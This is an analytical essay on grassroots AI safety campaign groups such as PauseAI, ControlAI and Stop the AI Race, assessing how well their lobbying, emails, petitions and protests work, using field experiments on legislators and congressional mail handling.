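# The Tactics of Grassroots AI Safety Groups and How Well They Work

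## Who the groups are, what they do and how a tactic could work

Grassroots AI safety groups are organizations in which volunteers try to slow, halt or regulate the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They write to legislators, march past company offices, hand out leaflets and talk to journalists. PauseAI, the best known of them, began as an online chat server in 2023, and several of the others are younger. Most want some form of pause in the development of more capable general-purpose AI, usually secured by an international treaty. The groups have little money. PauseAI, for example, ran for its first three years, in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000.

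Most of these campaigners fear that AI companies will build something nobody can control. The companies are trying to make systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work, including AI research. A system that does AI research well could help build a better successor, which could do the same in turn, and capabilities might then grow much faster than anyone's ability to check the systems' goals. Futurism quotes Michaël Trazzi, who organizes marches in San Francisco, arguing for a pause because AI that automates AI research and improves itself could cause human extinction. Some people inside the companies share the fear. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an American campaign page from autumn 2026, reprints a statement by Evan Hubinger, who heads a safety-testing effort at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the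 next decade at more than 10%.

Volunteers can be more pessimistic than that. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who thinks extinction could come within two years and has suspended her degree to campaign with PauseAI.

### The groups and their demands

PauseAI is an international federation founded by Joep Meindertsma. Its national chapters, in Britain, France, Germany, Australia and elsewhere, run their own campaigns under a shared set of values and positions. Joseph Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, describes the British chapter's main goal as a global pause under an international agency, which would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. The chapter also pushes for smaller measures, such as a law making developers liable for harms their AI enables.

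PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI and has its own leadership, although outsiders often credit or blame one for what the other does. PauseAI US asks for a global treaty against smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, and for federal and state safeguards in the meantime.

StopAI focuses on civil disobedience, which means openly and deliberately breaking rules or laws to make a point. Ben and Severin, two organizers who in 2025 looked for outreach groups to join, placed it at "the spicy end of this spectrum".

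Stop the AI Race, Trazzi's group, targets AI companies. It called a march on 21 March 2026 past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly commit to a global pause on the condition that every other major lab in the world credibly does the same.

Pull the Plug is a British group that starts from harms people already feel. Its call for a London march on 5 December 2026, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage. Its *About Us* page describes a nonviolent movement that is not against AI as such. The group wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make decisions, and to carry out those decisions.

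Irreplaceable's slogan is "Freeze AI Now". It called a national walkout in the United States for 20 October 2026 with 18 partner organizations, including the Sunrise Movement (climate), National Nurses United (a trade union), Public Citizen (consumer advocacy) and Stop the AI Race.

ControlAI started as a think tank, and its employees do its main work, which is briefing lawmakers. It also gives volunteers message templates for writing to representatives and guides to explaining AI risk. PauseAI has a small paid team too, but relies on volunteers for much of its campaigning.

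These demands differ in who has to act. PauseAI needs governments to sign a treaty, and Stop the AI Race needs a handful of executives to make a promise. Pull the Plug wants to change who decides, so one of its assemblies could in principle vote against a pause. Under both the treaty and the promise, each party would stop only if the others did, because a company or country that stopped alone would let its rivals get ahead.

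Groups also change targets in response to events. In September 2026, Michaël Trazzi announced a march at a few days' notice to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency (Trazzi 2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*).

### What volunteers spend their time on

A movement's tactical repertoire, as scholars of protest use the term, is the set of actions it knows how to perform and chooses from. The AI groups' repertoire is wide, and almost all of it comes from older causes. PauseAI sorts its tactics by the time a person can spare: five minutes for sharing a post, an hour for leafleting or writing letters, five hours for a protest or a meeting with a politician, and five days a week for helping with strategy. PauseAI's *Take action* also lists street stalls, petitions, articles, videos and memes. Pull the Plug recruits people for art, music and film. The most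 extreme tactic is the hunger strike. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office, and *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* records Trazzi doing the same outside Google DeepMind's.

Meindertsma wrote that protests are "a small portion of what we do" at PauseAI and that most of the results had come from volunteer lobbying that the public doesn't see. He was replying to someone who had the impression that the group concentrated on media and protest. He had spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting. He also built a tool that helps volunteers write to their representatives, and ran workshops on using it. He thinks protests and lobbying support each other, because protests attract new volunteers, some of whom then lobby, and make the group's name more recognizable when volunteers lobby.

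Both the claim about time and the claim about results come from the founder. No group seems to have published a time log or volunteer survey that would settle the claim about time. The closest evidence is Miller's estimate that about 20 volunteers in the British chapter give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, not counting time at events, and that perhaps 100 turn up fairly reliably when someone prompts them.

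Meindertsma's picture seems to depend on whose hours one counts. Twenty people at three hours each is at least 60 hours a month. If the hundred each spend three hours at a single march, that is 300 hours. So in a month with a march, the movement as a whole may well spend most of its time marching, while its most committed members spend most of theirs on other things. Some of the work behind the scenes also goes into organizing the protests rather than lobbying. Miller reports that turnout closely follows how much of that work he and others put in, and that one protest in February 2025 was small because he was busy.

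The groups' stated aims fit Meindertsma's account better. PauseAI US names three areas of work: media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying. In Miller's list for the British chapter's first year, four of the main items involved politicians (an open letter, a film screening in Parliament, a parliamentary debate and a conference at the European Parliament), and one was a large march. PauseAI gives local organizers a sample plan with 10 opinion pieces and letters to the editor, 50 phone calls and 50 letters to Congress, along with public events and meetings at congressional offices. Lobbying therefore seems central to the core volunteers' work. PauseAI's *Take action* page also calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered", gamers' slang for something far stronger than it ought to be, but neither this praise nor the groups' activities establish whether lobbying produced most of the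 results.

### Four ways a tactic could work

Emails, marches and leaflets can each affect policy in more than one way, and it helps to consider these ways separately because they fail at different steps.

A tactic can work by showing legislators what voters want. Legislators want to keep their seats, and most have only a rough idea of what people in their district think about AI. A message from a constituent (someone who lives in the district) is a small piece of evidence. It can change a vote only if the legislator was unsure beforehand, sees the writer as typical of other voters, and expects those voters to remember. At a first meeting, a politician's staffer (an employee who takes meetings and advises) told a founder of PauseAI's Australian chapter that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. One message would be new information to that office, but not to one that had already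 received a thousand.

A tactic can also work by getting an issue onto the agenda of a legislature, which has many more problems than it has time to discuss. In Britain, Westminster Hall debates let members of Parliament discuss a subject without a binding vote. PauseAI UK proposed one on AI safety, which was held in December 2025. It sent every member a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that three members used the notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later put forward an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that the chapter had proposed. For this, a few members who were already sympathetic needed a reason to act, a date and a text, but nobody had to change their opinion. PauseAI US describes a broader form of agenda-setting, which is to move the "Overton window", the range of policies that people regard as respectable to discuss. Agenda-setting can fail if a debate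 takes place but nothing follows it.

Leaflets, talks and conversations are mainly meant to change minds. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) lists seven things ordinary people can do and puts candid talk with friends, family and colleagues first, arguing that people judge which views are sensible by listening to those they trust. Miller is less interested in changing minds. He thinks that larger organizations already do mass communication and that AI's own progress will alarm more people than any leaflet, so the British chapter tries to organize people who are already worried. If he is right, leaflets are mainly useful for finding the one passer-by in a hundred who already agrees, and their effect on everyone else hardly matters.

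Finally, a tactic can make refusing worse for its target than agreeing. A company may lose recruits, customers or the goodwill of its staff. A politician may fear blame, and Wiblin argues that politicians particularly dread being held responsible for a disaster they had been warned about. This pressure can work even on a target who remains entirely unconvinced. It fails when the target can easily withstand the harm, or when the harm falls on bystanders, who then resent the campaign.

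### Costly signals and the four displays

Wiblin claims that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. If so, a legislator who reads polls knows which way voters lean but not how much they care. Volunteers can supply that information through costly signals, which are actions that show how much someone cares because an indifferent person would not make the effort.

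People take an action only if they care enough about the issue to accept the time, money or embarrassment it involves. A legislator who sees the action can therefore infer that they care at least that much. A one-click message tells the legislator almost nothing about how much the sender cares, while a day off work and a long drive to a district office support a much stronger inference. But fewer people will take more demanding actions, so a campaign has to balance showing how strongly its supporters feel against showing how many there are.

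The legislator also has to be able to see how much effort a signal took. The Australian organizer whose first meeting went so badly had spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, but such an email can look much like one written in six minutes, so most of the signal is lost. When someone visits, the legislator can see the effort. Signals that take little effort are also easy to fake. Wiblin says that somebody is funding automated social media accounts to make support for the AI race look wider than it is.

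A hunger strike that lasts for weeks, as Reichstadter's 30-day strike did, leaves no doubt that the striker is sincere. But it shows only one person's commitment, and an executive or legislator can learn very little from it about how many others care even a tenth as much.

The sociologist Charles Tilly described four things that movements show the public: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means looking like people who should be taken seriously, through sober conduct, neat dress or the presence of clergy or mothers with children. Movements show unity with matching banners and a single demand, and numbers with headcounts and signatures. They show commitment by putting up with hardships such as bad weather, arrest or hunger, and costly signals are displays of this kind. The audience may be a legislator, a journalist or a passer-by deciding whether to join.

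The AI groups emphasize different qualities among the four. Miller wants the British chapter to use a measured tone and hopeful imagery, and counts it as a strength that many members have never campaigned before. This approach emphasizes worthiness. Irreplaceable's list of partners emphasizes numbers, at some risk to unity, since nurses, climate campaigners and people who expect human extinction want different things from a freeze. Trazzi cites the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants come from the AI safety community and half from groups such as those opposing data centers.

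A precise demand can draw people to a movement as well as put them off. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed away from a march about AI being bad in general, but joined this one because he admired how precise its demand for a conditional pause was. This is one man's account, and the people put off by that precision did not write reports about it.

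### How to tell whether a tactic worked

PauseAI's sample plan for local organizers lists outputs, which are things a group does, such as 50 calls and 50 letters. It doesn't list outcomes, which are changes in the target's behavior, such as a vote, a public statement or a new company policy. The plan openly assumes that elected officials are more likely to respond to highly visible causes with substantial public pressure behind them, but a volunteer could complete it without learning whether that is true. ControlAI's early campaign in Britain comes closer to an outcome. According to Ben and Severin's 2025 account, its staff had talked to 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, and 31 had agreed to publicly oppose the development of superintelligence. Signing is a change in behavior, though an easy one, and all 70 members had already been willing to take a meeting.

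Even a real outcome doesn't show what would have happened without the action, which researchers call the counterfactual. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Reporting at the time established that Google had not given the British government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller presents these two facts without drawing a conclusion, and they don't support much of one. The letter may have changed Google's mind, or Google may have planned the access anyway.

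Irreplaceable is less careful about its own model, the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Its page says that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", which implies that the rally influenced the two governments but doesn't show that it did.

A field experiment estimates what would have happened without a tactic by choosing its targets at random. Researchers might take 200 legislators, have volunteers phone a randomly chosen half, and compare how the two halves vote. Because the choice was random, the halves should be alike on average in everything except the calls, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the calls. The method suits cheap actions that volunteers can repeat on many targets. It works very badly for a treaty or a million-person march, since there is only one of each, and it is less reliable when legislators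 who got calls talk to colleagues who did not.

When researchers can't assign a tactic at random, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, where the assignment happens by chance. Rain, for example, lowers turnout at a march but has nothing to do with how a town leans politically, so a researcher can compare towns where it rained with towns where it didn't. The weak point is the assumption that rain affects later politics only through the march.

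An observational study compares places or people as they are, which makes effects hard to isolate here because volunteers do not choose targets at random. They write to legislators who seem friendly, and groups grow where concern is already high. London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023. Miller offers this as some evidence that the British chapter makes a difference, but concedes that there are "a million confounders". London also has Google DeepMind's headquarters and hundreds of AI safety researchers.

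The groups' own reports make up nearly all the direct evidence on AI campaigns. They come from people who witnessed the events but who also need donations. Vael Gates (2026) warns in the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the organizations wrote most of the summaries themselves and that nobody has independently verified the claims. Asking the groups for details helps to show how much a claim amounts to. For example, Miller's post said that a film screening in Parliament had helped to inform members of both houses about AI legislation, which was true but suggested a larger audience than came. When Trazzi, whose film it was, asked how many had attended, Miller said two members of the Commons, one of the Lords and four or five staffers.

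Experiments from other causes, used carefully, can fill some of the gap. Phone calls might work better on AI than they did in a campaign on an old, partisan issue, because many legislators have no settled position on AI yet. But the experiments might also overstate what calls can do, because changing a legislator's vote on a minor bill is easier than winning their support for a treaty that a rich industry opposes.

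The AI groups are hard to evaluate because a legislator who starts talking about a pause may be responding to someone else, even though hardly anyone else is organizing volunteers to ask for one. A volunteer who phoned a congressional office in autumn 2026 was one small influence among several much larger ones. In September alone, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Senator Bernie Sanders promoted a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Kate Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million spent on that year's American elections by AI-focused super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on campaigns. The side favoring lighter regulation spent $27.9 million and the side favoring more spent $44.4 million. PauseAI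 UK, by comparison, costs about £100,000 a year. Gage also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Worse, the pushes are connected. Miller expects his chapter to grow mainly as AI becomes more capable, because each advance worries more people. The same advances worry legislators, so volunteer numbers and political attention would rise together even if neither affected the other. Sign-ups did jump in that same September, but both would rise whether the volunteers were succeeding or irrelevant.

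The largest payoff these groups hope for depends on a single unlikely event, which no track record can confirm in advance. Miller described a scenario in which protests keep doubling in size, an AI catastrophe short of extinction alarms the public, a million people march in London and the prime minister opens negotiations for a pause. Trazzi multiplied rough probabilities of 0.5 for continued doubling, 0.1 for the catastrophe and 0.1 for the government's response, and got 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are not independent, since a government is much likelier to respond after a catastrophe, and put the chance of a catastrophe nearer 0.3. He called the chance of a response fairly high but gave no figure. If it is one half, the product is 7.5%, fifteen times Trazzi's number, and nothing in the record so far favors either estimate. Trazzi added that one would still have to ask whether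 such a march would happen without PauseAI, and how far Britain could lead the rest of the world to a treaty. Miller thinks PauseAI will go on existing in some form with or without a donor's money, so the donor should ask how much larger the protests would be with it.

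## Emails, phone calls and petitions to legislators

Emailing or phoning a legislator takes a few minutes and no training, so groups often ask new supporters to do this first. Interns and junior staffers almost always read the emails and answer the calls instead of the legislator, and they routinely just add most messages to a tally.

### A message's path through a congressional office

A member of the House of Representatives can employ at most 18 full-time staff. In 2020, the average House office received an estimated 65,000 emails, or 1,250 a week. *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a guide for advocates, explains how offices handle these emails.

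Staff first check the sender's address, because the office wants to hear from its own voters. Whether the sender is a constituent can matter more than the content of the message. In the interviews behind Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*, offices gave a constituent's form email priority over a personal message from a non-constituent. A volunteer in Boston who writes to the 98 senators from other states is probably wasting most of that effort, even if the letters are excellent.

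The office then logs the message. Software records emails automatically, but staff have to enter phone calls by hand. LegBranch's *Managing constituent correspondence* describes a survey of House offices in which 95% recorded every letter and email, while 79% recorded calls. In the other fifth of offices, only the person who answered a call may remember it.

To answer a constituent's letter, a staffer called a legislative correspondent looks for a stock reply on the topic. If the office has one, it goes out after a quick approval. Otherwise, the legislative director and the chief of staff often help write one. One study found that the member personally approves new replies in 42% of offices and helps approve the reuse of old ones in 28%. The first letter an office gets about superintelligence may therefore reach more senior people than later ones, because the office has to decide the member's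 position. Most later writers get a stock reply. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Summary of Constituent Correspondence Tactics*, which advises offices on handling mail, recommends a generic "I'm listening" response for about 70% of it.

A friendly reply from a legislator is weak evidence of support, so volunteers who count such replies as wins will count too many. *Experiments in Advocacy* (50CAN, 2023) summarizes an experiment in which Grose, Malhotra and colleagues had letters for and against immigration sent to all 100 US senators. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention their pro-immigration actions to writers who favored immigration as to writers who opposed it.

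Finally, the office counts its mail. In a 2015 study, 92% of offices compiled a mail report for other staff, and 66% did so weekly. About a third listed every issue with a count, but 49% listed only the top issues, most often three or five of them. Only 11% separated messages for and against, and a quarter quoted constituents. About half of offices therefore leave AI out of the report unless it draws enough messages to rank with subjects like health care. One staffer put the threshold at "enough to make a batch". Thirty messages in one week might reach that threshold even if thirty spread over a year would not, which is a reason to tie an email drive to a date.

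Senior people in an office see a message in its original words only if a junior staffer picks it out. Some offices did this for anything unique or interesting, some when a letter represented a large volume of mail, and some when the staffer needed advice on a sensitive or technical answer. One office did it for senders who were important in the district. A letter that asks a hard question about AI, which no stock reply covers, therefore has a better chance than one that only states a view. It also helps to send the letter to the legislator's Washington office. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* says that Washington offices handle policy, while district offices mostly handle constituent services.

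### Parliament and official petitions

British members of Parliament (MPs) have far fewer staff to read their mail than members of the US House of Representatives. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who met most of those lawmakers for ControlAI, writes that a typical MP has two to five staffers. But an MP represents roughly 100,000 people, compared with about 760,000 for a House member, so one email comes from a larger share of the constituency. MPs' offices also check addresses by asking for a postcode, because by convention MPs take up only their own constituents' concerns.

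In Britain, party managers called whips tell MPs how to vote on most bills, so an email has little chance of changing a vote. An MP is freer to sign a statement, put a written question to the government or forward the email to a minister, whose department normally drafts an answer. Volunteers are therefore better off asking for one of these. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, so volunteers can't appeal to them as voters.

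Britain also has an official petition site with fixed thresholds, which Congress lacks. The government publishes a written response to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers those that reach 100,000 for a debate, usually in Westminster Hall. Petitions stay open for six months, and only British citizens and UK residents may sign. The site shows how many signatures came from each constituency, which makes an official petition more useful to MPs as evidence about their voters than one on a commercial site.

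A few MPs can get a debate by asking for one, which takes much less work than collecting 100,000 signatures. The Backbench Business Committee, which allocates debating time to backbench MPs, approved a Westminster Hall debate on the risks of advanced AI that ControlAI's supporters had pursued without reaching any petition threshold. For a small group, seeking the 10,000 signatures that prompt a government response seems more worthwhile, since the response puts the government's position in writing, where MPs and journalists can hold ministers to it.

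In an experiment that 50CAN describes, van de Rijt and colleagues randomly set each of 400 Change.org petitions to show 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. The petitions that already looked popular attracted more new signatures, though the effect was modest. A group should probably recruit its first fifty signers before it publicizes a petition.

Levine and Kline, also cited in 50CAN's review, found that warning people about a threat can make them less likely to sign a petition. They sent emails about climate change to 101,451 people on an environmental group's list. Adding a paragraph on how climate change threatened readers' food supply or health moved opinions toward the environmental position, but cut petition signing by 15% and 13%, respectively. In a later experiment with 100,708 people, a message about the health benefits of clean energy raised signing above the standard appeal, and one about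 current harms lowered it. This is a concern for groups that campaign on extinction, although the threats in these emails were personal and fairly mundane, so the result may not carry over. A group with a large list could test this by sending half of it an appeal that mentions extinction and the other half one that doesn't.

The largest AI petitions have no official status. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Well over 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Because the signatories come from all over the world, a legislator can't tell from the total what voters in one district think, so the statement's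 influence depends on its famous signatories and press coverage. The institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no major lab announced a pause in response.

### Form messages and personal ones

Advocates usually tell volunteers to write in their own words. Most of the support for this advice comes from asking congressional staff. ClickZ's *Traditional Tops Social for Congressional Advocacy* reports on the Congressional Management Foundation's 2011 survey of more than 250 staffers. Of these, 19% said individualized emails had a lot of positive influence on an undecided member, and another 69% said they had some.

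Staff distrust identical messages. In *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, an older survey by the foundation, half of staff believed that campaigns sent such messages without the constituent's knowledge or consent, and another quarter weren't sure. The foundation's later *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* compiles results from its surveys since 2003, including some newer ones. The foundation summarizes that research in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress*, saying that identical emails are becoming less effective and that groups should put quality before quantity.

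Staff gave these answers in a questionnaire, and they have reasons to slant them. Few people who work for an elected official want to say that constituents have no influence. Staff also have to process form mail, which they estimate is at least two-thirds of what they receive, so they would like less of it whether or not it works. Nearly all the Faunalytics interviewees were annoyed by form letters, yet some offices still tallied them and gave them the same weight as personal letters.

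An experiment on staff avoids part of this problem. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 senior staffers from 91 offices. The survey asked each to imagine that 2, 20 or 200 letters had arrived about a bill, and randomly varied who had sent them. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of staffers thought them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a nonprofit citizens' group. More than a third of staffers who read about the citizens' group called its letters "not at all representative".

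The researchers also varied whether the letters had similar or different wording, but did not report the effect, so the study doesn't show whether personal letters work better than form letters. Each experimental group had only 17 to 36 staffers. In a group of 36, the five-percentage-point gap between constituents and group members amounts to fewer than two people, so it could easily be chance. The advantage of employees is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. A volunteer who works at the local hospital or car plant might therefore benefit from mentioning it, although the experiment tested letters from many employees of one firm, not a letter from a single employee.

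In the same survey, staffers were badly wrong about what their constituents wanted on all five issues the researchers checked, including gun background checks and the minimum wage. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were further off. Offices that misjudge their voters on these issues are unlikely to have a good estimate of what they want on AI, which is a reason for constituents to write.

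Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argues that a large volume of mail used to be informative because sending it took postage, time and organizing. An extra email now takes almost no money or effort, so legislators rely instead on whether they trust the sender. In his survey of state legislators, a larger volume of messages had no effect on their response to prominent issues and a negative effect on their response to obscure ones. Perhaps legislators suspect that a flood of mail about an obscure issue is manufactured.

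### Why 500 emails can count for less than 30 letters

A worked example makes the logic clearer. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that concern about AI is widespread in her district and an 80% chance that it is rare. The odds that it is widespread are therefore 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule tells her how to change those odds when mail arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this mail if concern is widespread ÷ chance of this mail if concern is rare)

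First, suppose she receives 500 one-click emails from a national campaign with a big mailing list. The campaign could produce that many almost anywhere, so suppose the chance of her getting them is 60% if concern is widespread and 40% if it is rare. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds that concern is widespread from 0.25 to 0.375, and her estimate of the probability from 20% to 27%.

Now suppose she instead gets 30 personal letters, each with its own argument and each from someone who clearly spent part of an evening writing it. The chance of that might be 30% in a worried district and 3% in a district where few people care. Because the letters are ten times as likely in a worried district, the odds that hers is worried rise from 0.25 to 2.5, and her estimate of the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

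She learned little from the 500 emails because they were more likely to arrive than the letters, whether or not the district was concerned. If 500 people had emailed without a campaign prompting them, there would be almost no chance that the district was unconcerned, and the emails would be much stronger evidence than the letters. She needs to know how hard it was to get the messages sent. For the same reason, a campaign gains less than it might expect by doubling the size of its mailing list.

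### Experiments on actual votes

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University has run two field experiments on how constituents' messages affect votes. In New Hampshire, he worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly split 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's email software directed supporters to the legislators in one group. In his 2009 study, the emails had a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, an analysis of such campaigns on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, or 12 votes among 60 legislators, from an average of only three emails per legislator.

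A New Hampshire legislator has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails represent the same share of constituents as about 100 emails to a British MP or 760 to a member of the US House of Representatives. The senders probably used form letters, although Bergan doesn't specify. If so, the best evidence that emails can change votes comes from form letters, which staff say they ignore.

In the Michigan experiment, Bergan and Cole (2014, *Call Your Legislator*) randomly assigned 148 state legislators to get 22, 33, 65 or no calls about a bill requiring schools to have a policy against bullying. A consulting firm called constituents, told them about a boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. It connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Being assigned calls made a legislator about 12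 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

These callers had not sought out the issue. Somebody phoned them at home, read them a script and connected them to a legislator's office, so they gave up only a few minutes, though the staffer who answered might not have known that. The number of calls made no detectable difference. Legislators who got 65 calls responded slightly less than the others, but that could be due to chance. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. Bergan expects smaller effects on more public and polarized issues, since bullying got little media coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it.

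*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found that lobbying had no effect in four field experiments in two state legislatures. The experiments tested lobbyists, not constituents, though people sometimes cite them as evidence against contacting legislators. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who was a regular at the legislature briefed members in person about bills to help veterans. He reached 22 of his 24 assigned legislators, and they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills than legislators he did not contact. When a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same information to other members, support rose by an estimated four percentage points.

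In the other three experiments, the lobbyist emailed legislators about college funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter. In two of them, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet and included a research sheet with a random half of the requests, so those experiments could measure the effect of adding the sheet but not the effect of the request itself. In the last one, the lobbyist did not contact the control group, but no legislator in either group tweeted.

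The results are consistent with each other if a message's effect depends on who sends it. Legislators already know what a lobbyist wants, and hearing it again teaches them nothing about voters. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 field experiment by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's staffer made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson tested the effect of giving legislators only information about voters' opinions. They polled 10,690 New Mexicans about a spending plan and gave a random half of legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote with local opinion. Among the rest, 50CAN reports, the correlation between local opinion and votes was almost zero.

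That is encouraging for AI campaigns, because polls tend to support their positions and few legislators have seen a poll of their own district. A volunteer could attach one to a letter. But a poll would push a legislator toward whatever the voters think, so it would backfire in a district where most voters like the local data centers.

Results also depend on what legislators are asked to do. They have to vote anyway, but tweeting or adding a signature takes initiative. The study closest to the British case is *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?*, a field experiment in which constituents emailed Canadian MPs. The researchers coded 18,776 tweets from 335 members and found no overall increase in pro-climate posts among those who received emails, though they found some evidence of an effect within the governing Liberal Party. Canada has strong party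 discipline like Britain's, and climate was already a familiar issue there. For a British group asking MPs to speak up about AI, this null result is at least as relevant as the American successes.

Even when messages work, other influences on legislators are stronger. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators with how their own districts voted in referendums on the same laws. The legislators matched majority opinion 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes much better than their constituents' opinions did. Legislators may also dismiss letters from people who disagree with them. In a study by Butler and Dynes, described by Social Science Space, policymakers rated an imaginary constituent as less knowledgeable when that person disagreed with them. This is less of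 a problem for messages about AI as long as legislators have not taken a side on the issue.

*Writing Your Representatives* uses Bergan's two experiments to estimate the cost of passing a bill by messaging legislators. It estimates that changing the outcome of a vote takes 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. After assigning a dollar value to volunteers' time, it puts the cost of passing a bill at about $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress. It describes $58 million as probably worth paying for a federal version of the AI safety laws that California and New York passed in 2025.

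These figures are less reliable than they look, mainly because the model depends on an effect per message and the Michigan results don't provide a stable one. A 12-point effect is 0.55 points per call when divided by 22 calls, but only 0.18 when divided by 65. If the first few calls produce nearly all the effect, a campaign should spread its calls over as many offices as possible and stop at about twenty per office. That is hard for AI safety groups because so many of their volunteers live in London, the San Francisco Bay Area and a few other cities, so a new volunteer in rural Ohio may add more to a call drive than a fiftieth in Berkeley.

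### What AI campaigns have gotten from messages

The clearest numbers from an AI campaign come from ControlAI in Britain. It asks parliamentarians to sign a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed. lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails through its online tool, and credit those emails directly with about 5 to 10 of the signatures. This is 4% to 8% of the total, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature. Most of the other signatures came from face-to-face briefings by staff.

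The two writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft. They don't explain how they decided which signatures to credit to the emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also helped indirectly, by making the problem more salient to MPs while trusted colleagues were signing up. A count of direct conversions would miss that effect. But some of the 5 to 10 might have signed anyway after talking to those colleagues.

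Emails look less wasteful when measured in hours. At two minutes each, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 33 to 67 hours. ControlAI had about three people working full-time on parliamentary work for sixteen months, or roughly 7,200 hours, for the remaining 115 to 120 signatures, which is around 60 hours per signature. These estimates are much too rough to rank the two methods, and the emails might have produced nothing without the briefings. Still, emailing spreads the time across many people, and a thousand people can each spare two minutes far more easily than one person can spare a working week.

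An older British campaign, which lgonza uses as a comparison, won more signatures from MPs per writer. From 2005 onward, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law, or one for about every 485 writers. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. However, signing a motion is easier than signing a statement about human extinction, and the campaign had the support of more than 100 organizations and a public that already accepted that climate change was a problem.

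A single letter is sometimes enough to get a meeting. A Tasmanian volunteer with PauseAI's Australian chapter wrote once to their MP, was offered a meeting, and asked a more experienced member to attend instead. Volunteers tell stories like this because the letter worked, and nobody collects the letters that got no answer. But the story fits the experimental evidence that early messages to an office matter most. The chapter now shares sample emails and compares the responses. If members also log the emails that fail, the chapter could eventually work out how often emails succeed.

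In the United States, AI campaigners have run call and email drives on several bills, but it is hard to credit the outcomes to anyone. In 2024, supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, wrote to and phoned Governor Gavin Newsom, but he vetoed it. In 2025, AI safety groups joined child-safety advocates and many others in urging people to call their senators about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Republican governors and most state attorneys general had also objected to the ban, and the near-unanimous vote suggests that the outcome didn't depend on any one group's phone calls.

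Organized constituent contact is also fairly new in AI safety. *Talking to Congress*, a 2024 review for AI policy groups, drew on ten conversations with current and former congressional staff, who generally thought constituents' messages were likely to have an impact in the right circumstances. The review found little research that measured this impact directly, and few AI safety groups that were focusing on constituent contact at the time.

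### Messages written by AI

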